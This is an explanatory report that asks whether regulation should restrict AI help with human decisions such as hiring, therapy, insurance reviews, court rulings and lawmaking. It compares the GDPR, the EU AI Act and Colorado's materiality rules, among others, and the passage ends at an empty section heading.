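# Should regulation restrict AI help with particular human decisions, and on what evidence?

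## What does it mean to restrict AI help with a human decision?

People now make many decisions about other people with help from AI systems. A judge setting bail may see a score for the defendant's risk of reoffending, a manager may ask a chatbot which of two employees to let go, and a doctor may read a program's list of likely diagnoses. In response, many laws require a person to make the final decision. A restriction on AI help goes further by requiring that person to do some or all of the work without the AI, even when the decision is clearly theirs.

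AI help with a human decision is generally called decision support. The AI produces an output (a score, ranking, recommendation, summary or draft) for a person who then decides. An automated decision takes effect without real human judgement. A reserved decision is a decision, or a step in one, that a law requires a person to make and for which it forbids or limits AI help. Whether the law should create more reserved decisions depends first on what counts as help, which includes more than a recommendation on a screen.

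### Where AI can enter

A manager with one vacancy may have two hundred applications and time for eight interviews. Hiring is a fair example because HR departments use AI in it more than in any other area. SHRM surveyed 1,908 HR professionals, mostly about their own organisations, for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. About 39% had AI in their HR function, and recruiting was the most common area, at 27%. SHRM reported in March 2026 that seven of the ten most common uses are in recruiting.

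A manager deciding whom to interview first needs facts about the applicants. Software can extract dates, job titles and qualifications from two hundred CVs, and a language model can cut each CV to five lines. Neither step involves an opinion about whom to interview, but either can determine who gets an interview. If a summary omits the sentence explaining a two-year career gap, the manager will see the gap without the explanation.

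The next kind of help is scoring. The software gives each applicant a number for how well they fit the job, and the manager decides what score is high enough. A recommendation names the eight applicants to interview. Scoring formally leaves much more of the decision to the manager, but when there are eight interview slots and the list is sorted by score, the top eight names are a recommendation even if nobody labels them as one.

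The manager can also use AI after making the choice. The manager may pick eight people unaided and then ask a chatbot to write up why the other 192 were rejected. A tribunal would read the reasons on file, which may not be the manager's own. Or the manager may show the chatbot the finished list and ask who was overlooked.

Engineers have long used a scheme like this. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can automate some more than others. So no single level describes how much AI went into a decision. The manager might leave all the fact-gathering to AI and still make the selection without it.

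Language models have added to the roles AI can play in human decisions. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on language models in human decisions and found 17 distinct roles. The model may process data for a later step, apply a set of written criteria, give a second opinion, or argue against the person's choice, which the person has usually had to record first. In 48 of the papers, the model filled at least two roles at once, which makes it harder to draft a rule about only one of them.

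Much of the research on AI-assisted decisions has looked at a single arrangement. The AI makes a prediction and a recommendation, and the user accepts or rejects it, as *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes. Evidence from emergency medicine suggests that AI can influence a decision before it recommends anything. In the experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants often made their first decisions while reading a display that gathered and combined information about the patient. A rule against recommendations would not restrict that kind of influence.

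A police case from Birmingham shows how much a decision can depend on fact-gathering. In October 2025 the city barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that the city council made the decision on the advice of a safety advisory group, which had acted on a recommendation from West Midlands Police (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 14th January 2026*). People decided at every step, but the chief constable admitted that a false claim used to help justify the ban came from Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant (Computing, *West Midlands police admit AI error*).

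The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), is still investigating. One allegation the IOPC (2026) set out in August is that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Others concern human failings, such as an unbalanced account of the risk the fans posed, so it would be wrong to blame the ban on Copilot alone. But a law requiring a person to make the final decision would not have changed anything in this case.

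### Why a rule on automated decisions leaves support alone

The best-known rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that the right covers processing that happens without human intervention and has legal effects or significantly affects the person.

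If the hiring software ranks the two hundred applicants, invites the top eight and rejects the rest, the rule clearly applies. If the software instead shows the ranking to the manager, who considers it and invites the same eight, the outcome is the same for every applicant, but the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing. Courts can ask whether the manager's part was real or a formality. A manager who honestly weighs the ranking and then follows it should pass that test, but a restriction on AI help would affect that manager.

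The line between supporting a decision and making it is even harder to draw when a decision has several stages. Binns and Veale (2021) point out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that an automated step early in a process can rule out outcomes whatever a person does later, and that focusing on the final step can distract from the earlier one. Suppose a filter removes 150 of 200 applications before the manager sees them, and the manager then chooses freely among the remaining 50 with the help of an AI ranking. The AI supported the manager's decision about those 50, but no person decided anything about the other 150, even though the employer can truthfully report that a manager chose whom to interview.

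Binns and Veale also note that it can be unclear where in such a process "the decision" lies. In Birmingham, accounts differ even about which people made it. Mahmood attributed the ban to the council, while the Home Affairs Committee of the House of Commons describes an announcement that the safety advisory group had decided on it. A law that reserves "the decision" to a person needs to specify which step that is.

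### From a ban to a mandate

A legislature has more options than allowing or banning AI help. Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, made a similar point about organisations, which can bar access to AI output, allow it for some tasks, attach warnings to it, or make staff look at it before they proceed. Laws could take at least six forms, listed here roughly from strictest on AI to loosest.

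| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | A judge forbids everyone in chambers to use AI on a case. |
| No AI at one stage | Software may extract facts from CVs, but may not score the applicants. |
| AI only after the person has recorded a view | A manager files eight names before seeing the software's ranking. |
| AI allowed if a person decides | A benefits officer may read a recommendation but must make the decision. |
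| AI allowed once tested | A hospital may use a diagnostic tool after a trial on patients like its own. |
| AI required | A doctor must view the software's suggestion before choosing a treatment. |

Some judges already impose a complete ban on their own staff. In a survey of US federal judges, described in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), about 20% said they formally prohibit AI in chambers. Another 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban, a third permit or encourage it, and 24.1% have no official policy. Of the 502 judges randomly sampled, 112 replied, so the percentages are rough, but they show that judges in the same federal system restrict AI to very different degrees.

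Requiring people to record their own view first is meant to protect independent thought while keeping the AI's help. The worry is anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their own toward it. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), participants often felt that an assistant's recommendations came too early and took away the chance to think for themselves. The paper also cautions against suggestions that arrive too late to contribute to a person's reasoning. These are participants' impressions rather than measured errors, but they point to a real drawback of the requirement, since a manager who has already committed to eight names may dismiss the AI's ranking.

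The table's order does not always hold. "Allowed once tested" is looser than "allowed if a person decides" only if products can pass the test and passing frees the user from other conditions. If no product passes, the testing requirement amounts to a ban. A law could also require both a test and a human decision. Testing would be new to many employers. In SHRM's survey, 56% of the human resources professionals who answered the question said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

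A mandate to use AI is also permissive only towards the AI, because it takes away the doctor's freedom to ignore the software. The case for it rests on the doctor's weaknesses. Bhatt and Sargeant suggest that even experienced doctors might benefit from a nudge to look at an AI's predictions, because it could counteract overconfidence. Anyone who favours restrictions because people misuse AI advice has to consider that people may also misuse the freedom to do without it.

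### The terms that studies use

Much of the argument about these rules depends on whether AI makes human decisions better or worse. A study can compare decisions made by the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with AI. If the employer could later identify the strong applicants, it might find that the manager alone picked four strong candidates out of eight, the software alone picked six, and the manager using the software picked five.

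The manager's improvement from four to five is what researchers call augmentation, which means that a human with AI does better than the human alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines synergy as the combination doing better than both the human and the AI acting independently. There is no synergy here, because the software would have done better without the manager. This example is invented, but the pattern also appears in research. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of 420 papers, found augmentation on average but no synergy.

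The two measures bear on different legal questions. If the law already bars software from making the decision, the practical choice is between the manager alone and the manager with AI, so augmentation is the comparison that matters. The lack of synergy is a reason to ask whether the manager improves on the software, or whether the two could work together better, but it is not by itself a reason to take the software away.

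Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, including when it is wrong, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Trusting a tool that has proved reliable is not automation bias, provided the person still checks its output enough. An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. For example, the manager overrides the software when she interviews the applicant it ranked 31st because she knows how demanding his last job was. She may be right or wrong to do so, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of the quality of anyone's judgement.

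Deskilling is a decline in how well people perform unaided after they have worked with AI. Similarly, a driver who has come to rely on a satnav may get lost without it. In *Who Deserves This Promotion?*, published by Santa Clara University, the ethicist Ann Skeet warns that managers who rely on AI to assess and rank their staff are letting their own critical thinking atrophy. Her warning is a prediction, and confirming it would require testing managers' unaided judgement before and after they start using AI.

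### Why the question is pressing in 2026

A regulator examining a bail score or a CV-ranking product could once start with the purchase, which involved a vendor, a contract, a stated purpose and a version of the software to test. Such products still exist, but much AI help now comes from general-purpose models that people open in another window.

The CV-writing site Resume Builder surveyed 1,342 US managers in June 2025. Axios reported in *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) that 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about their direct reports. A little over half of the managers who used AI in personnel matters used ChatGPT, and others used Copilot or Gemini. Only a third had formal training in what the tools can and cannot do. One in five always or often let AI decide without human input, according to the law firm Proskauer's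 account of the survey. Proskauer's lawyers thought that such use may be more extensive than employers realise.

As Axios pointed out, the survey does not show what the managers asked AI to do. Some may have been tidying notes for a performance review, and others may have been asking whom to lay off. An inspector would have the same problem, since the same assistant can do both and only the manager's question determines which it does.

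Judges and nurses also use AI in their work. More than 60% of the judges in Northwestern's survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% used any tool weekly or daily. They favoured specialised legal products. Judges may also receive work that others wrote with AI. One speaker in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* warned that student externs who learned to write with generative AI may assume that it is acceptable in chambers. According to a Wolters Kluwer Health report covered by Becker's Hospital Review in *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*, 46% of US nurses use generative AI in their roles.

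Gallup found in February 2026 that 52% of managers and 67% of leaders use AI at least a few times a week where their employers provide it. Frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). In the manager's hiring decision, that means gathering facts and drafting reasons, which a rule about the final choice does not cover.

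A restriction that applies only to products sold for hiring or sentencing would miss most of this. To cover it, a restriction would have to govern what the manager or the judge does, and someone would have to be able to find out what they did, which took time in Birmingham. Computing reported that the chief constable's admission about Copilot came weeks after he had repeatedly denied to Parliament that any AI tools were involved.

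## Which decisions do laws already reserve for people?

Lawmakers have mostly regulated AI help one kind of decision at a time. The resulting rules tend to be milder than bans on AI, though news reports and officials often call them that. The main examples cover six kinds of decision.

| Decision | Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the police suspect of future crime | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | In force since February 2025 |
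| How to treat a therapy client | Illinois therapy act | In force since August 2025 |
| Whether a health insurer refuses care | California's SB 1120 | In force since January 2025 |
| How a court rules | India's court regulations | Draft |
| What goes into a law | Amendment to California's constitution | Planned for introduction on 7 December |
| Whether to use nuclear weapons | US–China statement of 2024 | Political statement only |

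### Police suspicion and the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. Article 5(1)(d) bans using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. Police software that flags a man as a likely burglar based only on his age, address and debts would break this rule.

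The same article exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if detectives have CCTV footage of a man climbing out of a burgled house, they may use software to help judge his part in the burglary. Police can therefore still use AI to decide whom to suspect, but they first need some evidence of what the person did.

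The Act's preamble bases this ban on the presumption of innocence, which requires the authorities to judge people on their actual behaviour. This reason applies however well the software works, because an accurate profile would violate the presumption as much as an inaccurate one. The preamble cites no evidence about how police officers perform with AI, and its reasoning does not require any.

For most other serious decisions, the Act allows AI help but regulates it. Its high-risk list includes tools for hiring, deciding on public benefits, and helping judges research and apply the law. Article 14 requires makers to design these tools so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the tool's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of the risk of automation bias.

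Stricter rules apply to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses, EU or national law can waive this check where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

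According to a recital in the Act, AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and the final decision must remain a human activity. A recital explains the law but does not impose a duty of its own. A judge who reads an AI's suggested ruling, thinks about it and adopts it would act consistently with this recital.

### What the AI Act exempts and what applies now

Article 6(3) exempts some tools from the high-risk rules even when people use them for a listed decision. The tool must pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. An AI output's influence is material if it affects the decision enough for the law to apply. The tool must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve something a person has already finished, check for departures from past decisions, or prepare for an assessment.

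For the manager with two hundred applications, software that copies dates and job titles from CVs into a spreadsheet would probably qualify for the exemption. Software that scores the applicants would not, because the exemption never covers profiling. A tool that summarises each CV is harder to classify, because it looks like preparation but can change who gets an interview.

The company that makes the tool is the first to judge whether it qualifies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not change this. The company must document its assessment before it puts the tool on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. The company must still register the tool in a public EU database, though the amendment reduced the information required.

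Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Act's original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 6(3) and 14, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and judging legal cases, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union said it postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance too costly.

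Even then, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An employer could therefore buy CV-ranking software in 2029 that was not designed to meet Article 14.

### Therapy in Illinois

An Illinois law passed in August 2025 prohibits anyone from using AI for "therapeutic decision-making" but allows its use for administrative and supplementary support, according to the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025). The department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

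The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows therapists a good deal of help from AI. AI may schedule appointments, process insurance claims, write up therapy notes and look for services to refer a client to. It may also analyse anonymised data to track clients' progress, if a licensed professional reviews the results. If the therapist records or transcribes a session, the client must first be told in writing what the AI is for and agree to its use.

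The therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct any therapeutic communication with clients. The ban is weaker for treatment plans, which AI may not generate "without review and approval by the licensed professional". This suggests that a therapist may adopt an AI draft after reading it. The statute leaves some doubt, because it also limits therapists to using AI for administrative and supplementary support, and its examples of that support do not include treatment plans. In June 2025, before the governor signed the bill, the Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025) described a stricter rule, under which therapists could not use AI to make any treatment plans.

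The statute has no such exception for detecting emotions or mental states. A therapist would break the law by using a program that listened to a session and flagged that the client sounded suicidal, even if she meant to check its output against her own judgement. The statute therefore restricts decision support, because it takes information away from a therapist who would still have made the decision herself.

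The purpose clause of Illinois's act prohibiting AI therapy refers to protecting people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. Officials also wanted to protect Illinois therapists' jobs and children who use chatbots, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). State Representative Hernandez compared an AI therapist to a chatbot that imitates a doctor and diagnoses a patient's stomach pain.

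These are mostly reasons to stop AI from posing as a therapist. They are much weaker reasons to stop a licensed therapist from consulting AI while remaining responsible for the client. Protecting jobs is an exception, but it would justify a restriction even if AI help made therapy better. The purpose clause cites no evidence on how therapists perform with or without AI.

Texas has a looser rule for health care. According to the National Law Review, SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners to oversee AI-generated medical decisions and to tell patients about the AI. A Texas doctor can therefore start from an AI's diagnosis as long as she reviews it.

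### Refusals of health care in California

When a doctor asks a health insurer to pay for a treatment, the insurer may first review whether the patient needs it. In these reviews, California's SB 1120 bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on their own and requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision about medical necessity, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. The tools must also rely on the individual patient's records and circumstances.

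AI can still do most of the work that leads to a refusal, including reading the patient's file, comparing it with the insurer's criteria and recommending that the insurer refuse. The California Department of Insurance's guidance on the law, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), calls such software "decision support tools".

California already allowed only licensed clinicians to deny care on grounds of medical necessity, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1120* (2024). The bill mainly added conditions on the software, such as openness to inspection, periodic review of its performance and a ban on discrimination. Three insurance associations opposed the bill unless its author removed the requirement for a clinician's final approval.

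The committee gave more evidence than Illinois did, including a lawsuit that accused UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to cut off rehabilitative care for elderly patients. It also described a model that, during testing, recommended sending pneumonia patients with asthma home because they had died less often in the data. They had died less often because hospitals gave them extra care. Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, concluded that trained medical professionals "need to have the final say".

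Another of the committee's examples counts against that remedy. Doctors used a tool developed in 2007 to estimate whether a woman who had given birth by caesarean could safely have a vaginal birth next time. The tool gave Black and Latino women lower chances of success than white women, and the committee says doctors performed more caesareans on them as a result. Those doctors already made the final decision, so if the committee is right, that safeguard did not protect patients from a biased tool.

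The committee also reported figures that favour AI help in breast cancer screening. One company said its software matched human radiologists as the second reader of each scan, and in a Hungarian clinic the technology raised the detection rate by 13%. These figures aren't evidence about insurers' reviewers, who may have less time for each case and may work for an employer that saves money when they refuse.

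Senator Elizabeth Warren and colleagues from both parties wanted to go further than California. In a June 2024 letter that the committee quotes, they asked the federal Medicare agency to prohibit AI tools in coverage denials until a systematic review of their use was complete. The ban would have prevented people reviewing claims from using AI's advice, as well as preventing AI from making the decisions.

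### Judges in India and France

India's Supreme Court has proposed some of the strictest limits on AI advice to judges. Its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would ban AI risk scoring in the courts for any purpose, including predicting whether a defendant will flee or reoffend, deciding eligibility for bail, and assessing the credibility of parties and witnesses. A judge setting bail could not look at a risk score however well it had performed in tests, and no authority could make an exception.

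The draft would, however, allow AI output on sentencing or on how to decide a case, provided it is "advisory only" and the judge evaluates it independently. The judge could therefore receive a suggestion of five years in prison but not an estimate of the chance that the defendant will reoffend. If the AI based that suggestion partly on a prediction of the defendant's future conduct, it would presumably break another of the draft's bans, but the judge might have no way of knowing.

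The draft regulations covered in The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) would forbid a court to reach an outcome through AI alone. The article overstates this by reporting that the draft strictly forbids the use of AI for reaching judgments and sentences. With approval and supervision, courts could use AI for legal research, summaries, translation and transcription. They would start from a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and anyone who restricted a tool would have to record the reasons in writing.

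The Pioneer attributes the need for rules to AI tools that invented legal precedents, some of which influenced judgments. The draft rules published by the Supreme Court of India address this problem mainly by requiring reasonable care to verify AI output, though the responsible officer could skip the check by recording a reason. Their absolute ban applies to risk scores, a different technology with different faults. In its notice publishing the draft, the court cited principles such as human primacy and judicial independence, but no research on judges who use AI.

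The rules may still change. The Supreme Court of India extended the public comment period to 15 July 2026, and in late November the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft.

People sometimes mention Article 33 of France's March 2019 justice reform law alongside these, but it restricts the profiling of judges and court clerks and doesn't stop a judge from asking an AI how to decide a case. It forbids anyone to reuse judges' and clerks' identities to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their jobs. A law firm may search French judgments with AI, but it may not use them to work out how a particular judge tends to rule on unfair dismissals. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that such profiles could lead to pressure on judges or to litigants choosing their court.

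### Writing laws

California Assembly member Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026). The amendment would need two-thirds majorities in both houses and then voter approval.

Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, and Krell does not propose to ban it from drafting. She wants to preserve "the primacy of human decision making", and was uneasy that her colleagues might come to depend on AI. Legislators in other states have disclosed using ChatGPT and similar models to draft parts of bills, but those disclosures are not evidence that the resulting laws were worse.

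A law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in its creation, which is an unusually severe penalty. Krell did not explain to NPR how anyone would establish that this had happened. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that such a rule needs to state precisely what it bans and who may not use it.

The difficulty is greater because legislators often do not write their own bills. Staff draft many of them, and lobbyists supply others that legislators adopt with few changes. A legislator who introduces a lobbyist's bill without reading it has still formally made a human decision. A court would need a reason to treat a chatbot's bill differently if the same legislator had voted for it.

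### Nuclear weapons and military decisions

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. This is a political commitment, with no inspections or penalties to enforce it.

The promise made in Lima also covers only the decision itself. Either country could use AI to analyze satellite data, estimate whether missiles are on their way and rank the possible responses. A president with a few minutes to choose would probably rely heavily on that information, and doing so would not break the promise.

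The two governments discussed the subject again when President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

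Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the Lima statement, but "involved" may be a weaker requirement than "control", since an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is still involved. Under either version, commanders can still take advice from AI.

### Where the law forbids the advice itself

Most of these rules let AI advise but reserve the final decision for a person. In October 2025, the National Law Review surveyed American and European limits on AI more broadly and concluded that they generally require disclosure, human oversight and a way to challenge the outcome, rather than banning AI's capabilities.

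The few outright bans on advice all cover AI that infers what a person feels or will do. The EU forbids predictions of crime that rest only on profiling, and its AI Act bars employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. India's draft forbids risk scores in court, and Illinois forbids therapists to use AI that detects emotions.

Lawmakers have been much more tolerant of AI that recommends what to do with a person than of AI that scores the person's risk. An insurer's software is allowed to recommend refusing treatment, and under India's draft an AI could suggest a prison sentence. Yet a recommendation seems at least as likely as a risk score to sway the person who decides. The official reasons for these rules include no comparison of how well people decide with and without the AI's advice. Where the advice is lawful, the protection depends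 on the clinician or judge doing more than approving it.

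## How can a rule tell a human decision from approval of an AI's output?

If software picks eight of two hundred job applicants and a manager approves them without opening a CV, a law that covers only decisions software makes on its own may not apply. A law that applies whenever AI has any influence would cover this case, but it would also cover a manager who read all two hundred CVs and used a language model to tidy her notes.

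Most legislators have looked for a threshold between these extremes, but they disagree widely about where to set it. A useful test case is a manager who honestly considers an AI's ranking and then follows it.

| Rule | What brings a decision under it | The manager who considers the ranking and follows it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated processing, which can include a score that someone else relies on heavily | Usually outside |
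| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | No meaningful human involvement | Outside |
| California's privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Outside, if her review meets three conditions |
| Canada's directive | A system that assists or replaces an official's judgement | Inside, but only in federal bodies |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | An output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Inside, unless the employer can rebut a presumption |

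### From the GDPR to Canada's directive

A process that ends in a real human decision normally falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the EU's Court of Justice made that harder to rely on in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-scoring agency, gave her a poor score. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

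Otherwise, the court reasoned, borrowers would lose protection, because the agency knew how it had calculated the score but would have no duties under Article 22, while the bank would have to explain a score it did not understand. By the same reasoning, a company that sells CV scores might be making automated decisions even if a manager at the employer sends out the invitations. The ruling does not settle how closely the manager must follow the scores. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, and an employer that follows a ranking three times out of four would be a harder case.

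Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. Courts can therefore use the GDPR to identify a sham review, at least when somebody sues and the company has to describe what its reviewers did.

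The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A–22D, in force since February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The test matters less in the UK than in the EU, because the UK now allows most automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

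California's privacy regulations take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement exempts a decision from them only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the AI's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who clicks "approve" on an AI's ranking of job applicants without reading anything fails this test. If she weighs the ranking against the CVs, she passes, and her employer need not give applicants the notice, or the choice to opt out or appeal, that the regulations might otherwise require.

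Other Californian rules apply more broadly to employment. The state's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, cover systems that merely facilitate a human decision about a job, and they require employers to keep the related records for four years. An employer may therefore have to keep records about a ranking tool that the privacy regulations do not cover. SB 947, which the governor signed in September 2026, deals specifically with discipline and dismissal.

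Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal bodies and covers any system that assists or replaces an official's judgement. Each body must rate its system's likely impact from level I to level IV. At levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. That requirement is the directive's main safeguard for the most serious decisions, yet an official could formally meet it by signing off on the system's output.

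### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado has made the most detailed attempt to distinguish a considered decision from mere approval. The Colorado Department of Law's earlier *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* divide profiling into solely automated processing, automated processing that a human reviews, and automated processing in which a human is involved. All three can require a risk assessment. The state's new act uses a single threshold instead.

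The governor signed the act on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It does not cover bail decisions. Most doctors and hospitals are exempt unless they are acting as employers.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an AI output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical uses do not count. The act also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer and produce no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. This probably exempts software that shortens each CV to five lines.

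An employer whose AI crosses the threshold may still follow the AI's advice, but it must tell applicants that it uses the AI. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain what part the AI played. It must then offer a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review.

The act's definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe whether a score affected a manager's choice. The legislature allowed the attorney general to address this with presumptions and examples. In August his office published two possible standards. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), both presumed influence in some circumstances, they differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut, and businesses would find the second easier to satisfy. The office chose the second and adopted the final rules on 19 November.

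*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the text the state adopted. Rule 6.2 covers an output that produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person. If the employer reviewed the output "before or during the decision-making process", it is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision.

The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the manager and her work. It can show that she did "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the act's term for automated decision-making technology). It can also show that she had "the time reasonably necessary", the authority to conduct her own review, and enough expertise in the subject. Evidence that the employer "made a decision that was not consistent with the ADMT ..." also counts.

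In the rules' hiring example, a manager studies work samples and interviews every candidate, but also looks at each candidate's AI score. The score "is still presumed to have had a Material Influence" because she saw it while deciding. She can probably rebut that presumption, "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If she instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, she has no evidence to rebut it.

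This is clearly better than asking whether a human made the final decision, because both managers did. It also gives employers a reason to allow enough time for each applicant. Staney, who writes for recruiters, points out that employers bought these tools to screen applicants faster, and that Colorado may now treat that speed as evidence against them.

But the evidence that rebuts the presumption shows that the manager was careful, whereas the act's test is whether the score affected the outcome. A manager can read every work sample, conduct every interview and still mark a candidate down because she saw his score of 43. If her employer kept good notes, her decision could fall outside the act even though the score changed it. In effect, Colorado's rule tests the quality of the review and treats a good one as proof that the AI had little influence.

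The employer also first judges for itself whether it can rebut the presumption. If it concludes that its managers' reviews were independent enough, it may decide that the act does not apply and send rejected applicants no explanation of the AI's role. Those applicants may then never learn that they received a score they could complain about. Companies that make AI tools have a similar advantage under the EU's AI Act, because they are the first to assess whether their tools are exempt.

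### What business and privacy groups object to

The US Chamber of Commerce thinks the presumption is too broad. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that it "conflates correlation with causation" and "penalizes accuracy", because it would apply to a trained reviewer who reaches the same result as the software for her own reasons. Crenshaw added that it would remove much of the incentive to have a human review decisions at all.

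Crenshaw was writing about the October draft, which presumed influence only when the output was consistent with the outcome. The adopted wording that Staney quotes has no such condition, so the objection applies at least as strongly. The objection is also logically correct, because if one applicant is far better than the rest, the software and an independent manager will both choose her.

The objection is weaker against a presumption that employers can rebut. A reviewer who had her own reasons, like the one the Chamber describes, could usually show what they were, and her employer holds the records that would help her. A state investigator would find it much harder to prove what she would have done without the score. The argument about incentives is even weaker, because under the adopted rules a documented human review is an employer's main way to rebut the presumption.

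CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the threshold in the act itself. It noted that a "non-de minimis factor" is a far lower bar than California's "replace or substantially replace", and warned that the lower bar could disrupt routine business and employment. A company that operates in both states may owe applicants an explanation when a manager uses a ranking in Denver, but nothing under California's privacy regulations when the manager uses the same ranking in Los Angeles.

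The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), together with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, objected from the other side. EPIC called the October draft a positive step, but its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let companies using these systems "continue to avoid responsibility". The rebuttal gives that worry some support, because a large employer can train its managers to produce the right paperwork, and a rejected applicant cannot check whether the paperwork describes what happened.

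### A second decision without AI

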